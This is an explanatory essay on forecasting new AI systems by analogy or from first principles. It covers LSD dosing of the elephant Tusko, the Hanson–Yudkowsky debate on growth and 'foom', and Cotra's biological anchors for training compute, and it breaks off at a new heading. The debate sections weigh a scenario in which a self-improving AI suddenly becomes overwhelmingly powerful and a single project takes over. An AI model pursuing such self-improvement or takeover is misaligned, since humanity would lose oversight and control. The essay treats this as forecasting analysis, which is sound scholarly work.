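# Analogy and first principles in estimating the properties of new AI systems

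## Two ways to estimate what has not yet been observed

Scientists and engineers often need a number for something that nobody has observed. A pharmacologist has to choose a dose for a species that has never taken the drug, and an engineer has to work out how much load a bridge will carry before it is built. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have the same problem with machines that could match a human mind. No such machine exists to measure, but they want to know how much computing power one would need, how much electricity it would draw and how quickly an economy full of them would grow. Most of their estimates come either from the most similar thing already known, usually the human brain, or from a model of the causes that would produce the quantity.

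### The terms

An *estimate by analogy* takes a value from a known thing, the *comparison case*, and applies it to a new one, with or without adjustment. For example, a house buyer can estimate the heating cost by asking the neighbour for last winter's bill and adding a tenth if the house is a tenth larger than the neighbour's.

A *first-principles estimate* starts from a model of the causes. For the same house, the buyer would multiply the area of the walls and roof by the rate at which they leak heat and by the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. If 200 square metres of surface leak 1 watt per square metre for each degree of difference, and the house stays 10 degrees warmer than the air outside, the heating has to supply 2,000 watts. The buyer can then calculate the bill from the price of gas, without using any information about the neighbour's house.

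A forecaster with many past cases can use statistics about them instead of relying on a single similar case. A *reference class* is a set of past cases whose results are used to predict a new one, such as all the kitchens a builder has renovated in the last five years. Taking the *outside view* means predicting from the results of such a class and ignoring the details of the new case. If the builder's kitchens usually took eleven weeks, the next one probably will too. Taking the *inside view* means predicting from the details and internal workings of the new case. A couple who list the plumbing, tiling and painting and add up the days to get five weeks are taking the inside view. They will probably finish late, because their list leaves out delays they didn't foresee.

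A first-principles estimate and the couple's hopeful schedule are different kinds of inside view, so evidence that people plan kitchens badly is not evidence that they calculate heat loss badly.

The *narrow-band objection* to both analogies and reference classes is that all the known cases have nearly the same values of variables that will differ in the new case, so we cannot learn from them what those variables do. For example, someone who had only seen water between 5 and 30 degrees Celsius would have no reason to expect it to freeze at lower temperatures, even after thousands of observations.

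### A dose for an elephant

In August 1962 two psychiatrists at the University of Oklahoma, Louis Jolyon West and Chester Pierce, and a zoo veterinarian, Warren Thomas, injected Tusko, a male Asian elephant of just under three tonnes, with the hallucinogen LSD. They wanted to learn whether the drug would bring on musth, the weeks of violent behaviour that adult males go through each year. They had no earlier case in an elephant to guide the dose, and Whitfield (2006), in *In the Beat of a Heart*, reconstructs how they chose it. A tenth of a milligram makes a human delirious for hours, but a cat or a macaque needs at least ten times as much per kilogram of body weight as a human does. Based on those animals, the team chose 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, or 297 milligrams in total, which they thought was cautious. Tusko collapsed into continuous seizures five minutes after the injection and died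 an hour and forty minutes after it.

Ten years later, the physiologist Knut Schmidt-Nielsen recalculated the dose in his book *How Animals Work*. Healthcare Economist's *How much LSD should you give an elephant?* (2020) reproduces the passage. Schmidt-Nielsen compared the elephant with a 2.6-kilogram cat and with a 70-kilogram human who shows severe psychotic symptoms after 0.2 milligrams. He also tried scaling up the dose by different variables, including metabolic rate, the speed at which a body burns energy. He reasoned that a body with a slower metabolism also takes longer to get rid of a drug.

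The arithmetic is simple enough to check. Doses that follow body weight rise in direct proportion to it. Metabolic rate rises more slowly, with roughly the three-quarter power of weight, a regularity that biologists call Kleiber's rule after the animal researcher Max Kleiber. *Kleiber Rules!*, a physician's web page on scaling, turns the rule into a formula for doses:

new dose = known dose × (new weight ÷ known weight)^(3/4)

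Tusko weighed about 1,140 times as much as the cat. The three-quarter power of 1,140 is about 196, and 196 times the cat's dose of 0.26 milligrams is 51 milligrams.

| Comparison case | Variable | Schmidt-Nielsen's dose | Dose on recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | body weight | 297 mg | 297 mg |
| Cat | metabolic rate | 80 mg | 51 mg |
| Human | body weight | 8 mg | 8.5 mg |
| Human | metabolic rate | 3 mg | 3.3 mg |
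| Human | brain mass | 0.4 mg | 0.6 mg |

Three of the five doses hold up. The 80 milligrams, which Whitfield also gives, would need an exponent of about 0.81, so perhaps Schmidt-Nielsen used measured metabolic rates for the two species, which need not lie exactly on Kleiber's line. The 0.4 milligrams is somewhat low. It follows only from an elephant brain of about 3,000 grams, roughly twice the 1,400 grams of a human one, so the 30,000 grams in the passage as quoted must be a misprint. Erowid's *LSD Related Death of an Elephant* (2002), a page in an online library of drug information, says an elephant's brain is about three times the size of a human's, which would make the dose 0.6 milligrams. Erowid also credits the same book with different doses. Its 0.64 milligrams by brain size fits the larger brain, but for its 3.9 milligrams by metabolic rate, the arithmetic gives a result closer to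 the 3 in the quoted passage.

Even with the brain-mass figure corrected, reasonable estimates by analogy for the same question differ by a factor of up to about 500. The choice of animal contributes more to this spread than the choice of variable. Switching from cat to human while scaling by body weight cuts the dose by a factor of 35, whereas switching from body weight to brain mass while using the human as the comparison cuts it by a factor of 14.

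Scaling the cat's dose by metabolic rate also fails to give a reliable dose for the elephant. If metabolic rate were all that mattered, scaling from cats and from humans would give the same elephant dose, but the two results differ by a factor of about fifteen. Scaling from cats to humans by Kleiber's rule produces the same error, implying that a human needs about 3 milligrams of LSD when 0.2 is plenty. Schmidt-Nielsen noted that cats tolerate LSD unusually well, and correcting for size cannot remove a difference in sensitivity.

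Tusko's death is weaker evidence against the largest figure than most retellings suggest. The team tried to stop the seizures with 2,800 milligrams of promazine, a tranquilliser, and then with an unrecorded amount of pentobarbital, a barbiturate. Erowid reports wide speculation that the promazine killed him. Siegel (1984) later reported giving another elephant the same dose of LSD per kilogram without killing it. Choosing 297 milligrams was still reckless, because the team had a human figure that implied a dose less than a thirtieth as large. But Tusko's death cannot show which of the smaller doses was right. Researchers today largely avoid the question by giving a new species a low dose, raising it in steps and watching the animal, as Illinois Science Council's *LSD and the Elephant* describes. This works where a small trial is possible and its result carries over to the full-sized case.

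### Which class, and how wide a band

Even with a larger set of cases, an estimator must still choose which ones are comparable, as Schmidt-Nielsen had to choose between cat and human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made this point in *The Outside View's Domain*, an invented dialogue. His Plato argues, as the real one did in the *Phaedo*, that waking comes out of sleeping and that the living must likewise come out of the dead. A sceptic named Phaecrinon objects that death and sleep are different things. Plato answers that every manager of a late software project also claims to be different. The answer has some force, because anyone who dislikes the estimate from a reference class can raise the narrow-band objection. Phaecrinon then asks why life should belong with sleep and not with a candle, which burns down and does not light again the next day. Plato finds the resemblance to sleep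 self-evident, Phaecrinon does not, and neither has any further argument to offer.

One commenter on the dialogue expressed the difficulty in probability notation. Let *H* be the hypothesis, *D* the details of the new case and *I* the background information. A full prediction is *p*(*H* | *D*, *I*), the probability of the hypothesis given both. The outside view replaces it with *p*(*H* | *I*), but the forecaster decides which facts are details and which are background. A forecaster who treats the age of the house as background will compare the new kitchen with kitchens in old houses, while one who treats it as a detail will compare it with all kitchens. Both are outside views, but their averages may be weeks apart.

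Medicine offers a real example of the narrow band. In 1839 Sarrus, a mathematician, and Rameaux, a doctor, proposed to the French Royal Academy that metabolic rate follows the body's surface area, and so the two-thirds power of weight. According to *Kleiber Rules!*, clinicians remained content with this law long after biologists had abandoned it, because their patients weigh between about 1 and 100 kilograms, whereas biologists compare organisms across twenty-one orders of magnitude. A doctor would not notice the error, since the two-thirds and three-quarter rules differ by only 6% between an adult of 50 kilograms and one of 100. Between Schmidt-Nielsen's cat and Tusko, they differ by 80%. Someone would have had to choose a rule before dosing the elephant, and a lifetime of treating adults would hardly have helped them decide which was right.

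### Brains and machines

In *Man versus Beast*, a review of how drug doses scale between mammals, Mordenti (1986) attributes the success of such scaling to the anatomy, physiology, biochemistry and cell structure that most land mammals share. Cats and elephants are much more alike than the brains and computers that AI forecasters compare, which have none of these features in common.

Yet for many questions about AI the brain is the only comparison case on which everyone agrees. Existing AI systems are closer in construction to whatever comes next, and forecasters extrapolate from them too, but people still dispute whether any of them is generally intelligent. The human brain undoubtedly is. It also differs from a machine in at least five ways that matter for an estimate:

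- Speed: a neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while the transistors on a chip can switch billions of times a second.
- Size: an adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and has to fit in a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse.
- Energy supply: the brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which its owner has to eat. A machine takes its power from the grid, and its operator can buy more.
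- Copying: a trained AI model is a file. Given the hardware, its owner can run a thousand copies, each with everything the original has learned, whereas every new surgeon has to spend years learning surgery.
- Method of construction: natural selection shaped the brain by favouring whatever helped its owners to reproduce. Engineers choose the layout of an artificial network, the data and the objective, and a training algorithm then adjusts the network's connections.

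Human brains hardly vary on most of these properties, so the narrow-band objection applies to them most strongly. Including other animals widens the range of sizes but does little for the other properties, since their brains also consist of neurons, run on food, die with the animal and come from natural selection. Even the variation in size is hard to use. An elephant's brain is about three times the size of a human's, so scaling intelligence by brain mass alone would rank elephants above humans. Brain mass as a share of body weight is no better, since it puts humans barely ahead of rats. Whitfield gives about 1.5% for a rat and a tenth of that for an elephant, and Schmidt-Nielsen's figures give 2% for a human.

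Another commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue distinguished how powerful AI can become from how far a small team will get towards building it. The outside view suits the second question because small teams with large ambitions have a long record, but there is no such record for the first.

### A range between the two methods

The two methods overlap, and most real estimates combine them. An analogy can yield a number only after someone has decided which features matter, and that decision is a claim about causes. Schmidt-Nielsen's chapter *Body size and problems of scaling* (1972) recalls the emperor of Lilliput in *Gulliver's Travels*, who had to decide how much food Gulliver needed and arrived at 1,728 Lilliputian portions. Gulliver was twelve times as tall as his hosts, and 1,728 is twelve cubed, so the emperor implicitly assumed that food needs are proportional to body volume. Under Kleiber's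 rule, the same comparison gives about 268 portions.

To choose which variable to scale when setting a drug dose, a doctor needs to know what the drug does in the body, not only that one patient is half the size of another. *Kleiber Rules!* suggests that the first dose of a drug that blocks the nerves' signals to the muscles may depend on the volume of blood it has to fill, which rises in proportion to weight. The dose of aminophylline, an asthma drug, depends on how fast the body removes it, so it scales with weight to the three-quarter power.

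First-principles estimates rely on past cases just as heavily. The three-quarters exponent in Kleiber's rule came from measurements on animals. Physiologists then spent decades studying liver slices and whole dissected dogs to find the reason for it, with results that Whitfield calls inconclusive. The heat-loss calculation needs the rate at which the wall leaks heat, which someone had to measure on other walls. Yudkowsky's Plato makes the same point about engineers, who can design a moon rocket unlike any earlier machine only because they assume that each screw will behave as screws always have. Phaecrinon agrees, but replies that engineers still build detailed models of the rocket's insides and do more than collect statistics on whole rockets.

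Every estimate rests on past cases, but methods differ in whether those cases are whole systems or parts. An analogy is based on the observed result of a whole system, such as a brain or a cat. That result reflects every cause at work, including unknown ones, so the analogy is safe as long as those causes stay the same. A causal model uses facts about parts to work out how the whole will behave. It can therefore account for conditions that no earlier whole system has met, provided that the parts are well understood and the modeller has left none out.

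That proviso is hard to satisfy for AI. Engineers know exactly how fast a chip multiplies numbers, but they have no tested theory of how many multiplications, in what arrangement, make up a scientist. *The Outside View's Domain* concedes this weakness of the inside view, since people who understand the parts poorly will usually understand the whole even less. Yudkowsky still prefers arguments about internals because the parties can at least test what they disagree about, and he considers arguments from surface resemblance hopeless. The character Plato in his dialogue fairly replies that someone who has watched only humans sleep, and must estimate how long a cat sleeps, does best to start from eight hours, a poor estimate that may still be the best one available.

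## How fast growth would become: Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In November 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky began to argue on a shared blog about what would happen once machines could think as well as people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that rapidly makes itself more intelligent. Both men thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both expected economic growth to speed up when it did. Hanson estimated the new growth rate from economic history, while Yudkowsky reasoned from the causes of growth and declined to give a number.

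### From animal brains to industry

Hanson had made his estimate ten years earlier, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), where he tried to describe the history of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Nobody measured world product before modern times, so he used a series that the economic historian Bradford De Long had built from population estimates. Population could stand in for output because people lived close to subsistence for most of history, and an economy that produced more fed more people. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer ones based on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points over two million years.

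Three *growth modes* fitted these points well. Within a mode, output doubles at a fixed interval. Hanson called the three hunting, farming and industry, and he put the growth of animal brains before them, although he conceded that brain size is not directly comparable to output. Its doubling time comes from two trends in the fossil record. The mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years, and brain size relative to the two-thirds power of body size doubled every 50 million. The largest brains therefore grew by this many doublings per million years:

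1/50 + (2/3) × (1/70) ≈ 1/34

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 2.2 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

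The last column follows from Hanson's assumption that the next mode would outpace industry by about as much as each earlier mode had outpaced the one before it. He divided industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each earlier speed-up. (His own figure in the hunting row is 2.1 weeks, because he rounded differently.) An economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 67-million-fold in a year.

Hanson estimated the date of the next transition in a similar way. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. It has already doubled more than nine times since industry began to grow, so by that measure the transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the transition will come in 2072.

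A few months before the debate, Hanson presented the forecast to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250 and that the economy would double every week to a month. The article's own figures give somewhat longer doubling times. It puts the present doubling time at 15 years, which comes to three months when divided by 60 and three weeks when divided by 250. Starting from the paper's 6.3 years instead gives 38 days and 9 days, which is roughly the range he stated. Hanson had already explained the difference in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. He regarded the transition to industry as unfinished, with the doubling time still falling from 15 years towards about six.

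Hanson also proposed a cause for such fast growth, a cheap substitute for human workers. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so such a substitute would affect the whole economy at once. He expected it to come from *whole brain emulation*, in which engineers scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. The first machine might cost billions of dollars and the millionth copy only thousands. He thought that making workers on demand could easily double or quadruple the growth rate, and that falling computer prices and faster innovation would add to this. A formal model he had built of such an economy gave a doubling time of about a year, or possibly much less. But the factor of 60 to 250 comes only from the earlier transitions, not from these causes.

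### How much depends on the curve

Hanson himself called 1.3 to 2.3 weeks a remarkably precise estimate, but the precision comes from his choice of formula. In the same paper he fitted the same data with a plain sum of exponential terms. That version needs an extra term, doubling every 58 years, to cover the slow start of the industrial revolution, and it puts the next doubling time anywhere between about three weeks and four years. The formula he preferred lets an old mode and a new one mix more or less smoothly:

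output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the contributions of the two modes. When *a* is 1, the formula is the plain sum, and a larger *a* makes the switch between modes sharper. Both versions have the same number of free parameters and fit two million years of data about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. But their shortest and longest forecasts differ by a factor of more than 150.

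Hanson checked both formulas against the twentieth century, using only data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the changeover to industry at 2060 instead of 2020.

The preferred formula makes growth at the changeover the average of the old and new rates, which implies that world output was doubling every 12.5 years around 2020, or growing by 5.7% a year. Actual growth in the 2020s has been nearer 3%, a doubling in about 23 years. There is no sign yet of the 6.3-year doubling from which Hanson calculated the next mode's doubling time. If we start from 23 years instead, the same speed-ups give a next doubling time of one to two months.

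Errors in the prehistoric data matter less. The figures for the hunting mode use an estimate that about ten thousand people were alive two million years ago, but if the true number was ten times larger, the forecasts would change by less than a factor of two. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* doubts that elaborate mathematics can add much to verbal argument when the data are so bad. Hanson's two formulas suggest that better data on early humans would not settle how fast growth would become either.

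Hanson's wording varied between versions. He gave a range of one month to four years in his first announcement, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but in the later text quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, it only "could see" one. In the December 2000 abstract, in Hanson (2000), he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode.

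### Neurons running at the same speed

Yudkowsky's objection would hold even if Hanson's data were perfect. He raised it in discussing Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every couple of years. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had extended that trend well past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky answered that human engineers produced the trend, and that the statistics all come from "a domain of human neurons running at the same speed". If better-designed minds that think a million times faster take over the engineering, progress ought to speed up, however steady it was before. The same narrow-band objection applies to Hanson's modes of economic growth, since hunters, farmers and factory owners all thought at about the same speed.

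Yudkowsky sorted problems into three kinds according to how well people understand their causes. When each part behaves in a precisely predictable way, people can take a *strong inside view* and calculate a result no one has seen before, such as the path of the first moon rocket. When a problem is one of many with similar causes, and people tend to be too optimistic, the outside view does better, as with kitchen renovations. When the causes themselves have changed, the outside view fails too, and people are left with a *weak inside view*. They can picture the causes and draw loose conclusions, but only where the evidence strongly favors one side. By this standard, Yudkowsky could say that growth should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve.

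Yudkowsky warned against extending a pattern past a change in its causes. In 2008 he had no objection to extending Moore's law to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing the chips. He objected to extending it into a period when machines design them, unless the forecaster also explained how the machines would affect the trend. He thought "I just look at the data" was a fair way to make a guess, but that nobody who guessed this way should be surprised when the guess failed.

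Psychologists have tested the outside view on many kinds of everyday project, but Yudkowsky had no similar evidence for the weak inside view. He could not name a historical case in which someone had compared a loose causal argument with an extrapolated trend and then seen which was more accurate, though he acknowledged that he might not know enough history.

### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later found a precedent in economics, an argument that Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, the Phillips curve, while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. The bank then accepted higher inflation in the hope of lowering unemployment further. Employers and workers came to expect inflation and planned for it, so the curve shifted, and the country got both high inflation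 and high unemployment. Lucas concluded that economists who want to predict the effect of a new policy should model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law with a deliberately naive model. Suppose that engineers of constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that the engineers then start to run on the computers themselves. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on:

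18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

After 36 months computer speed is infinite. In continuous form, let y be the time that the engineers have experienced. Computer speed grows as e^y, and y now advances at the speed of the computers:

dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(c − t)

where c is a constant. The solution runs to infinity at time c, which is 26 months after the start if the engineers benefit from every small improvement at once. Yudkowsky did not believe either result as a forecast, since physical limits would intervene. He did believe that any reasonable model of how people make chips would show progress speeding up once the people thought faster.

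Yudkowsky's figure of a millionfold comes from physics. Neurons fire slowly and transmit signals at no more than 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. A mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it would still have to wait for factories and experiments. If engineers spend nine tenths of their time thinking and one tenth waiting, thinking a million times faster makes them only ten times faster overall. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect faster progress, but how much faster depends on the fraction of time spent waiting, which nobody has measured for a machine-run economy.

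Yudkowsky also thought that Hanson's range was too slow, and narrower than anyone could justify. Hanson's model of an economy of emulated brains only adds more workers. Yudkowsky expected larger returns from making minds bigger or faster, and the largest from designing them better, because no number of chimpanzees can replace a human engineer. Hanson replied to a draft that he had left these factors out of his formal model because every model leaves things out, not because he thought them negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but said the omission had biased the result in a predictable direction.

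### Who chooses the abstraction

Hanson disliked framing the dispute as surface resemblance against deep causes. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* he argued that every comparison uses an *abstraction*, a description that keeps some details and neglects others, and that an abstraction is good or bad only for a given purpose. To work out how hard a hammer hits, we need its length, the mass of its head and how well it recoils. Its colour and texture matter if we want to know whether it would look good on a wall, and for that purpose a mask with similar colours is similar to the hammer. For the creation of machine minds, Hanson chose the abstractions of economists who study innovation and growth. He claimed that, by their measures, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar to the coming transition.

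Hanson preferred these abstractions because other people had tested them. He wrote elsewhere in the debate that new theories are far too easy to invent, so we should test them where we know a lot before relying on them where we know little. Thousands of researchers had spent decades applying the concepts of growth economics to real cases, whereas Yudkowsky had developed his own concepts, which few analysts had adopted. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson denied that he believed in a hidden law of growth transitions. He said that past transitions supply a "useful if weak data-driven prior", a starting estimate for later evidence to correct. Dozens of factors had come and gone over a few million years, but overall growth had jumped only three times. He granted that AIs able to redesign their own minds would be a new factor, but without a special reason to think it more powerful than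 the others, he did not expect it to cause a sudden jump.

Yudkowsky answered in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that someone has to choose the abstraction, and does so by thinking about causes. Hanson had written that the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. But a ten-foot pin has little of either and still won't fit in the box. People who hear this immediately add shape to the list, because they picture trying to put the pin in. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had made a similar choice of abstraction by applying the word "singularity" to human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI alike, and that this nearly settled the argument before any evidence was offered.

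Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson's category was really just "things that do sudden growth speedups". Hanson replied that he meant a largely self-contained system whose overall ability grows suddenly because a feedback channel has widened. But that definition describes a cause, so Yudkowsky was right on this point. A comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* proposes a useful test, which is to state the past events without their labels. Output grew faster after some people began to plant crops, and faster again after others built factories. Described this way, the events give little basis for predicting what software will do when it rewrites itself.

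Hanson's demand for testing is still reasonable, and it applies to Yudkowsky's concepts too. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's "optimization process", which covers both natural selection and human thought, is at least as broad as Hanson's "singularity". But the tests Hanson relied on have the same limit as his data. Economists tested their concepts on economies in which humans did the thinking, so they cannot have learned how well those concepts work when something else does it.

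### The odds they gave

Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He understood Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10%. This was their largest disagreement, and Hanson again argued from past cases. In 1962, Doug Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a team that worked on this. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, which a small team cannot supply. Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI flabbergasting, because Engelbart's tools did not improve his engineers' brains.

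Yudkowsky also asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth modes did not continue. Hanson gave that a probability between a quarter and a half. He was therefore far less confident in his growth forecast than in his view that no single project would take over.

### How the predictions have fared

No economy run mainly by machines exists yet, so the forecast of a doubling every week to a month remains untested. The two men also made several smaller predictions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective from around 2023, compares these with what happened and puts Hanson slightly ahead overall.

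Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years entering common-sense facts into a database by hand. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI developers to import its contents, although he thought its abilities were unlikely to grow suddenly any time soon. Yudkowsky considered it almost worthless, because almost nothing would be left if someone replaced its English words with random symbols. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might hold too little knowledge or store it in the wrong format. Today's language models learned from ordinary text and do not need Cyc's database.

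Yudkowsky was also closer on brain emulation. Hanson expected emulation to arrive before other forms of machine intelligence, and he accepted the opinion of veteran AI researchers that success by other routes was many decades away. As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, but AI systems that are not copies of anyone's brain do a wide range of intellectual work. Hanson guessed that emulation would take two to six decades, or until between 2028 and 2068, so his dates could still prove correct.

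Hanson's view of computing power has held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a human could run on a desktop computer of 2008, or perhaps even of 1996, and he expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware. Hanson thought that AI advanced mostly when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. The retrospective dates the modern boom to 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger neural network than before, and developers have kept multiplying the computation they use. Yudkowsky's claim was about what is possible, and no one has shown that a desktop mind is impossible. But someone who believed him in 2008 would not have expected companies to compete by building ever larger data centres.

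The evidence on shared progress is more mixed. Yudkowsky expected AIs to have such different designs that improvements to one would be of little use to another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had for most technologies, and they did. Most leading systems now use variants of one design, the transformer, and good ideas spread quickly between companies. One commenter on the retrospective objects that two language models cannot pass knowledge directly to each other, and another adds that developers mostly train each new model from scratch. Developers do now train models on other models' written output, but this falls short of the trade in mental content that the two men had discussed.

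They also disagreed about whether an AI would need accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his view. Hanson answered that his own view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly. Language models are much broader tools and learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view, though their developers then improve them by trial and error.

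No project has pulled far ahead. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies have systems of broadly comparable strength, the lead changes often, and developers of freely downloadable models follow behind. The leading companies spend more than a small team could raise. This looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky's scenario begins when an AI can do most of the work of improving itself, and although AI systems have started to speed up AI research, none has yet taken it over.

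The retrospective concludes that Hanson's policy of relying on tested abstractions worked well, and it did for predictions about how human engineers and companies would develop a technology. But Yudkowsky himself recommended the outside view for problems whose causes stay the same, so we cannot tell from Hanson's successes whether his growth modes will still apply if the causes change.

Hanson has kept to the forecast in later writing. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he again assumes that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones. He concludes that it will come within roughly a century, that the economy will then take about five years to reach a doubling time of a month or less, and that the new mode will last only a year or so. The retrospective put his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at under 1% and Yudkowsky's at over 99%, but warned that the two may define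 catastrophe differently. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson could change his view of intelligence if he saw single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He would give particular weight to evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in an important architectural feature.

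## How much computing human-level AI needs: estimates from the brain

Hanson took his comparison case from economic history, but forecasters who want a date for human-level AI have more often started from the brain. They estimate how much computation a brain does, then ask when engineers will have that much. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known estimate of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988).

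Moravec began with the retina, because scientists understand its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. From it he estimated that a whole brain does about 10^13, or ten trillion, operations per second. He extrapolated the growth of supercomputers and predicted that they would reach this speed around 2010, so he expected human-level AI at about that time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but nobody had human-level AI in 2010. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with human breadth), credits Moravec with nearly perfect hardware forecasting.

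Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a mind but not to make one. This was a natural omission in 1988, when a programmer wrote a chess program and then ran it. Today's developers first *train* a neural network, using enormous numbers of examples to adjust its parameters, the numerical strengths of its connections. Training takes far more computation than running the network. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on the sort of computer that can run it would take tens or hundreds of years.

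### Six anchors

To forecast when *transformative AI* (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). *Grokking Bioanchors*, an explanation by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, describes how she used the brain as a proof of concept. Some amount of computation "trained" the human brain, so the same amount might train a machine. There are several ways to define training a brain, and Cotra worked out six, which she called biological anchors.

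She gave the most weight to three anchors based on neural networks. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain does between 10^13 and 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, per second. A middle value of 10^15 follows if the brain has 10^15 synapses, each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal is worth about one FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by ten, because the networks of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than nature. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she then estimated that a network doing 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Her formula for the training cost was:

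training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP the network does per second when it runs at human speed, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples. K and α come from experiments on how the need for data grows with a network's size. H is the *horizon length*, the number of seconds the network has to act before it can learn whether it acted well. The horizon is a second for playing a slot machine and may be years for founding a company.

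A simplified case shows how much the estimate depends on H. Suppose the network needs one example per parameter. If each example lasts a second, training takes 10^16 × 1 × 3 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^30 FLOP. If each lasts a year, training takes about 10^38 FLOP. Cotra's medians run from about 10^31 to 10^38, and she called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought networks trained on short horizons could do much of the work in customer service and routine programming. But natural selection may have shaped some human abilities by their results over generations, and a network that has to learn those may need examples lasting years.

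The *lifetime anchor* treats a person's growth to adulthood as the training run. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP in total. That is only about ten times what GPT-3 took, and it excludes everything a baby inherits. The *evolution anchor* counts the computation of every animal that has lived since the first neurons. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with some 10^20 animals alive at any moment, nearly all of them tiny worms, each doing perhaps 10^5 FLOP per second. The product is 10^41 FLOP. The *genome anchor* assumes that the network needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but has to learn them over a long horizon. It rests on the idea that evolution searched among compact genomes that build brains, and that researchers could search similarly.

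| Anchor | FLOP to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | between 10^31 and 10^38 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Summaries of the report differ on some of these values. The weights above come from Alexander's summary, while CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives 15% to short horizons and 20% to long ones. Both put 65% on the three horizons together. For the evolution anchor, Alexander gave 10^41 in 2022 but 10^45 in his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The multiplication above supports the lower number.

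Some readers have used the evolution anchor as an upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the anchor counts the animals' brains but leaves out their environment, which a computer would also have to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) wrote a report on the criticisms of this anchor.

### From an amount to a date

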